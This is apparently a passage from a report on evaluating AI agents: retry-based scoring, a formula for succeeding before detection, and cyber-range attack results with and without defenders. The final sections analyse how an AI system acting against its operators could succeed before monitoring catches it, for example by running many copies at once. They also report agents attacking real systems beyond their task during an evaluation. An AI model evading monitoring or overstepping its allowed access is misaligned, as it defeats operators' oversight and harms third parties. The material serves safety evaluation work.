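Even the 50% figures are imprecise. The note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to use on a live server with no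 backup.

### A single life without resets

An evaluator can test an agent for a setting without resets and still reset the environment between trials. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) did this in a study of what it calls single-life reinforcement learning. A simulated robot gets one trial of up to 200,000 steps to complete a task, with no resets and no human help. It has experience from a similar environment, but in the new one a mug might start in a different place, or wind might blow the robot off course. The researchers ran each trial ten times with different random seeds, and nothing carried over between runs. An evaluator can do the same with language-model agents by resetting between episodes and reporting pass@1.

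Across four tasks, a standard method that kept learning during the trial succeeded in 19 of 40 lives. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states lowered this to 15. The researchers' method, which rewards the robot for returning to situations that resemble the best parts of its earlier experience, succeeded in 35. With the standard method, the robot often drifted into unfamiliar situations and stayed there. The researchers suspect that resets are the cause, because an algorithm that is always reset in training never has to learn to recover from a bad position. The same might be true of language models that train on resettable tasks, but experiments with simulated robots can't establish that.

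The researchers assumed that these robots could still recover from any mistake, and modified one simulated animal so that it could right itself after falling over. Their results are therefore about the lack of resets, which is a milder problem than irreversible actions. A robot that has wandered off needs to keep working its way back, but an agent about to delete the only copy of a database needs to stop before it acts. Evaluators have to test these abilities separately, because an agent could be good at one and terrible at the other.

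### Building resets into real work

Much real work already includes ways to undo mistakes, because people make them too. Programmers keep every version of their code, and a coding agent can make twenty attempts on separate copies of a project so that the owner can keep the one that passes the tests. Companies back up their databases and try out changes on a staging copy, a replica of the live system that no customer uses. When an action can't be reversed, a compensating transaction may be enough. A refund, for example, returns both sides to roughly where they were, without erasing the payment. In such settings, pass@k is the right measure once the evaluator has subtracted the cost of any compensation, because allowing only a single attempt would understate what the agent can do for its user.

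The benefit can be large. Suppose an agent repairs the web service in 30% of attempts. Its owner gives it ten attempts on a staging copy and applies the first repair that passes the check to the live server. At least one attempt passes 97% of the time. If a repair that works on the copy also works on the live server 90% of the time, the service ends up working 87% of the time, compared with 30% from a single attempt on the live server. The 90% figure most needs checking, and it depends on how closely the copy matches the live server rather than on the agent.

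An evaluator who plans to rely on a backup should restore it once before the agent starts, to check that it works, and confirm that the agent's credentials can't delete it. If other people use the system, restoring the backup must also keep their work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, merging the two versions preserved the colleague's edit when it was in a different paragraph from the other edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge procedure left the decision to a person.

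Another option is to let the agent work freely but have a person approve any action it couldn't simply undo. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded runs under a rule like this and found that it would have interrupted the user about 1.6 times per run. Approvals help only if the person reads the requests, so the evaluator is then testing the person as well as the agent.

Many tasks mix actions that can be undone with actions that can't. An agent booking a flight can search and fill in the form as often as it likes, but it should pay only once. A single score for the whole task hides this difference. The evaluator should find the first action that can't be undone and score the work before it with pass@k, provided that someone can recognize a correctly completed form. From the payment onward, the evaluator should measure how often the agent gets it right in one attempt.

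## Estimating success when a failed attempt may be detected

Detection of a failed attempt can prevent an agent from trying again, even if the failure did no damage. A bank locks an account after a series of wrong passwords, and a company that catches its own agent opening forbidden files can revoke the agent's access. In such settings the retry baseline is too high, because it counts attempts that the agent would not get to make. An evaluator can correct for this with a rough estimate of how often failed attempts are detected.

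### The chance of succeeding first

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting someone who then prevents any further attempts. An attempt can end in success, with probability p, or in a detected failure, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the agent tries again. If the agent can keep trying, unnoticed failures only postpone the outcome, so the chance of succeeding before detection is

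p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table applies this to two agents from the web-service example, the third (which succeeds in 30% of attempts) and the second (5%):

| Setting | 30% per attempt | 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts, no detection | 97% | 40% |
| Unlimited attempts, d = 5% | 90% | 51% |
| Unlimited attempts, d = 20% | 68% | 21% |
| Unlimited attempts, d = 50% | 46% | 10% |
| Unlimited attempts, d = 100% | 30% | 5% |

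Allowing unlimited retries adds little when a failed attempt may be detected and stopped. At d = 20%, the agent with a 30% single-attempt success rate makes only 2.3 attempts on average before it succeeds or someone stops it. Its overall chance of success can never exceed p/d, so if a defender catches half of all failures, that chance is at most twice the single-attempt rate.

As with the retry baseline, the evaluator should apply the formula to each task and then average the results. If the 30% is an average of 60% on half of the tasks and zero on the rest, the estimated success rate at d = 20% is 44%, not the 68% obtained by applying the formula to the average.

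### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if detection never stops an attempt that would have succeeded. If detection is equally likely to stop attempts that would have succeeded and those that would have failed, the results must be multiplied by 1 − d, which lowers the 68% to 55% and the 46% to 23%.

It also assumes that detection stops the agent at once. If the agent can make two more attempts before anyone responds, the 68% rises to 84% and the 46% to 74%. So d should be the chance that someone notices and can act in time, which may be much lower than the chance that an alert appears in a log.

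The last big assumption is that p stays the same across attempts. *MAGIC* (2022), a method for estimating how often an organization will suffer cyber incidents, treats attacks as independent trials only where the organization does not react to them. Defenders who can't block an attacker may still fix the weakness it was probing. Suppose they notice every failure, and each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success. An agent with a 30% chance on its first attempt would then succeed only 49% of the time, even with unlimited attempts.

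Failed attempts can also make later ones easier. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the research organization RAND in which one AI model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models both kinds of learning. An attacker has to get through several defences, and each one it breaks stays broken for that attacker. If the defender detects an attacker, the defender removes it and repairs everything. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes 20 attempts on average to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. Lohn estimates a less than 5% chance that at least one attacker gets through.

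This is far too low because Lohn calculates the chance of staying undetected over the average number of failures, while the attackers who get through are the lucky ones who fail far fewer times. The formula above gives the exact chance of breaking one defence undetected, which is 51% when p and d are both 5%. The chance of breaking all 15 is that figure raised to the 15th power, or about one in 22,000. With 100,000 attackers, there is a 99% chance that at least one gets through.

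Lohn's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Doubling the number of defences to 30 lowers the 99% to about 0.02%, whereas halving the number of attackers lowers it only to 89%. A few more defences can make up for a huge increase in attackers, as long as the defences are independent.

### Recovery is exposed too

An agent that recovers from a failure within one episode can still be detected, even though it never makes a second attempt, because a defender can notice any of its actions. If an agent takes fifty actions and each has an independent 2% chance of alerting someone, all fifty pass unnoticed only 36% of the time.

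The relevant quantity is the number of exposed actions, meaning those someone else could notice. A command sent to a monitored server is exposed, but the model's reasoning about what to send usually isn't, unless its operator reads it.

Suppose a stuck agent can recover 60% of the time by taking fifty more exposed actions. The chance that all fifty go unnoticed is 36%, so the agent recovers unnoticed 22% of the time. A fresh attempt takes twenty exposed actions and works 30% of the time, so it succeeds unnoticed 20% of the time. Two fresh attempts use fewer actions than the recovery and raise the chance of unnoticed success to 29%. If recovery took only ten actions, it would succeed unnoticed 49% of the time and would clearly be the better choice.

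Restoring a test server between episodes erases the record of the last failure, but a real defender keeps the logs and remembers the intruder. Exposure therefore adds up across retries against a real defender, so an evaluator should count exposed actions over all the attempts needed to succeed.

The result depends on how detection works. If nobody is watching on half of all occasions and each action carries a 4% risk of detection on the others, the average risk is still 2%, but fifty actions now pass unnoticed 56% of the time. Some actions are also much more conspicuous than others.

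### What "The Last Ones" measured

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a practice network built for attacks). The range had no active defenders and no penalty for raising alerts, so detection could not affect the result.

AISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. Three complete successes are enough to show that it has this ability, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. AISI also said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

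The 30% success rate assumes that nobody interrupts an attempt partway through, so it can't simply be used as p for a monitored network. If each of the 32 steps involved a single exposed action with a 2% chance of ending the attempt, the success rate would fall from 30% to 16%. Real steps presumably take many actions each, so the drop could be larger.

Monitoring the network could also change how much a larger token budget helps. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers earlier models, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Some of those extra tokens go to extra actions, which carry no risk of detection when the network is unmonitored.

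A noisy run on this range is weak evidence that the model can't be careful, because nothing in the task called for caution.

By May, GPT-5.5 had also completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI repeated that its results did not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

### A harder network with nobody on duty

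AISI's next major result removed some of these doubts. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

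The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and repaired their own tools. This is good evidence of in-episode adaptation, and retries can't explain 12 successes out of 12. Even allowing for luck, the true success rate is probably at least 74%, so whether failed attempts are detected matters little compared with whether someone would have stepped in during a successful one.

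Results from Zero Energy can't be used to estimate success when a failed attempt may be detected. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team and no incident response by people or AI. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, which would have given a security team a long time to notice.

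### When the network fights back

Other tests do include defences, though of very different kinds. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether agents can keep their access to a system they have already broken into. Switching on the system's built-in security controls for the same 128 tasks lowered success within three attempts by 13 to 30 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. Agents often mistook a security block for an ordinary error and mostly repeated the blocked command with small changes. This is close to repetition in place, and each repetition gives anyone monitoring the system another chance to notice the agent.

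*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) adds decoy machines and, in some networks, a monitor that reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents set off decoys and left warning signs. But the software resets each task between runs, so the defender has no record of decoys that an agent set off in an earlier run. A best-of-three score would therefore include successes that a real defender might have prevented.

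Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders knew the network, had its administrator passwords and, on the two most realistic networks, got a 30-minute head start.

On a network modelled on a company, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours when there was no defender. Against a defender that also used Opus 4.6, it took over 6 machines in 12 hours and still won control of the network. On a military network, the attacker eventually took over 16 machines when there was no defender. When there was one, the defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it after 48, and the attacker took over no machines in almost seven hours.

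The attacker in that last contrast that faced no defender needed about 48 hours spread over several sessions. In its first session, which lasted just over four hours, it took over only three machines. At roughly equal time, the comparison is therefore closer to three machines against none, from one run each. A weaker defender on the same network put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, and the attacker still made no progress. Strong passwords and other existing protections seem to have been the main obstacles in that run.

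Some of the defenders' successes on simpler networks are also suspect. On a network with 30 machines, defenders cut the number of hidden flags the attacker captured from 20 to zero, but they did so by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A real company could not work that way, so an evaluator who adds a defender should check that ordinary users can still do their jobs.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) followed up with 20 defended runs, ten each on the company and military networks. The attacker won every run on the company network, while the defenders successfully defended or drew every run on the military one. The researchers counted one of these as a successful defence even though the attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended. Detection took between 8 minutes and more than two hours, and three attackers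 were never detected.

Detection did not determine the outcome of these runs. Defenders on the company network noticed most of the attackers and lost anyway, and on the military network one attacker went undetected and still took over nothing. An evaluator who used the share of attackers detected as d would badly misjudge both networks. The 20 runs also cover only two networks, so they are weak evidence about how defended networks fare in general.

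### Whether to include a defender

Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need active defenders. They found that Claude models in a standard coding harness solved every one of their hacking challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, although people helped by 2025 chatbots had struggled with the harder ones. Tests on passive targets are becoming so easy that they can't distinguish between models. They also leave out how AI helps defenders.

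Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on the defender's skill. On the company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker compromised 6 machines against the Opus defender and 11 against the weaker one, which had locked itself out of its own machine. An attacker's score on a defended range can therefore rise either because the attacker improved or because the defender made a mistake.

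An undefended test is cheaper and easier to compare across models, and it gives a rough upper limit on success against the same network with defenders. As a compromise, the evaluator can record every alert during undefended runs, ask security staff afterwards when they would have stepped in, and report how many runs had reached the goal by then. This would miss any change in the agent's behaviour in response to a live defender, but it would turn a result like Zero Energy's into a rough estimate for a staffed network.

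### Many targets or a single chance

How much detection matters also depends on what the agent loses when someone notices it. A criminal or spy with many possible targets may lose very little. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed, and each target detects half of the failed attempts and shuts the attacker out when it does. An attacker that keeps trying until it succeeds or is shut out gets into any given target about 10% of the time. Across 30 similar targets, it gets into at least one about 95% of the time.

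The number is realistic. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses a campaign, reported by Anthropic, in which a group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used an AI model to run most of an espionage operation against roughly 30 organizations. For such an attacker, one success in many attempts is a real capability, so pass@k is closer to the right measure than pass@1. Pass@k is also closer for an attacker who can practise on a private copy, where d is zero.

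The 95% figure depends on the targets not sharing detections. If the first target to notice the attack could warn all the others in time for them to block it, the attacker's overall chance of success would fall back to 10%.

An AI system acting against its operators' wishes is more likely to be in that position, because its operators control its access and can change the rules for every copy after noticing a single failure. If 1,000 copies of a model each make one forbidden attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, and nobody reacts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If the copies act one after another, and the operators detect half of the failures and withdraw every copy at the first detection, the chance is 0.2%. If all the copies act at once, the withdrawal comes too late and the chance is 63% again.

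An incident at AISI shows how a few detected episodes can affect all later ones. In August 2026, AISI reported on an exercise with seven models and 122 runs on two cyber ranges. In a small number of runs, agents used their internet access to act against real systems, beyond what their task allowed. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October.

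The agents lost their access only after what AISI calls sustained action against real people, and the loss was partly temporary. So a single failure may not end an AI system's chances. If its operators noticed only 1% of failures, a system with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed before being detected about half the time.

For an AI system that might act against its operators, an evaluator should start with its success rate in a single attempt and raise it according to how many failures the operators would miss. Recovery within an episode is especially important because a system with one chance can't count on a restart. The evaluator should record whether the system recovered and whether the operators' monitoring would have flagged it before it recovered.
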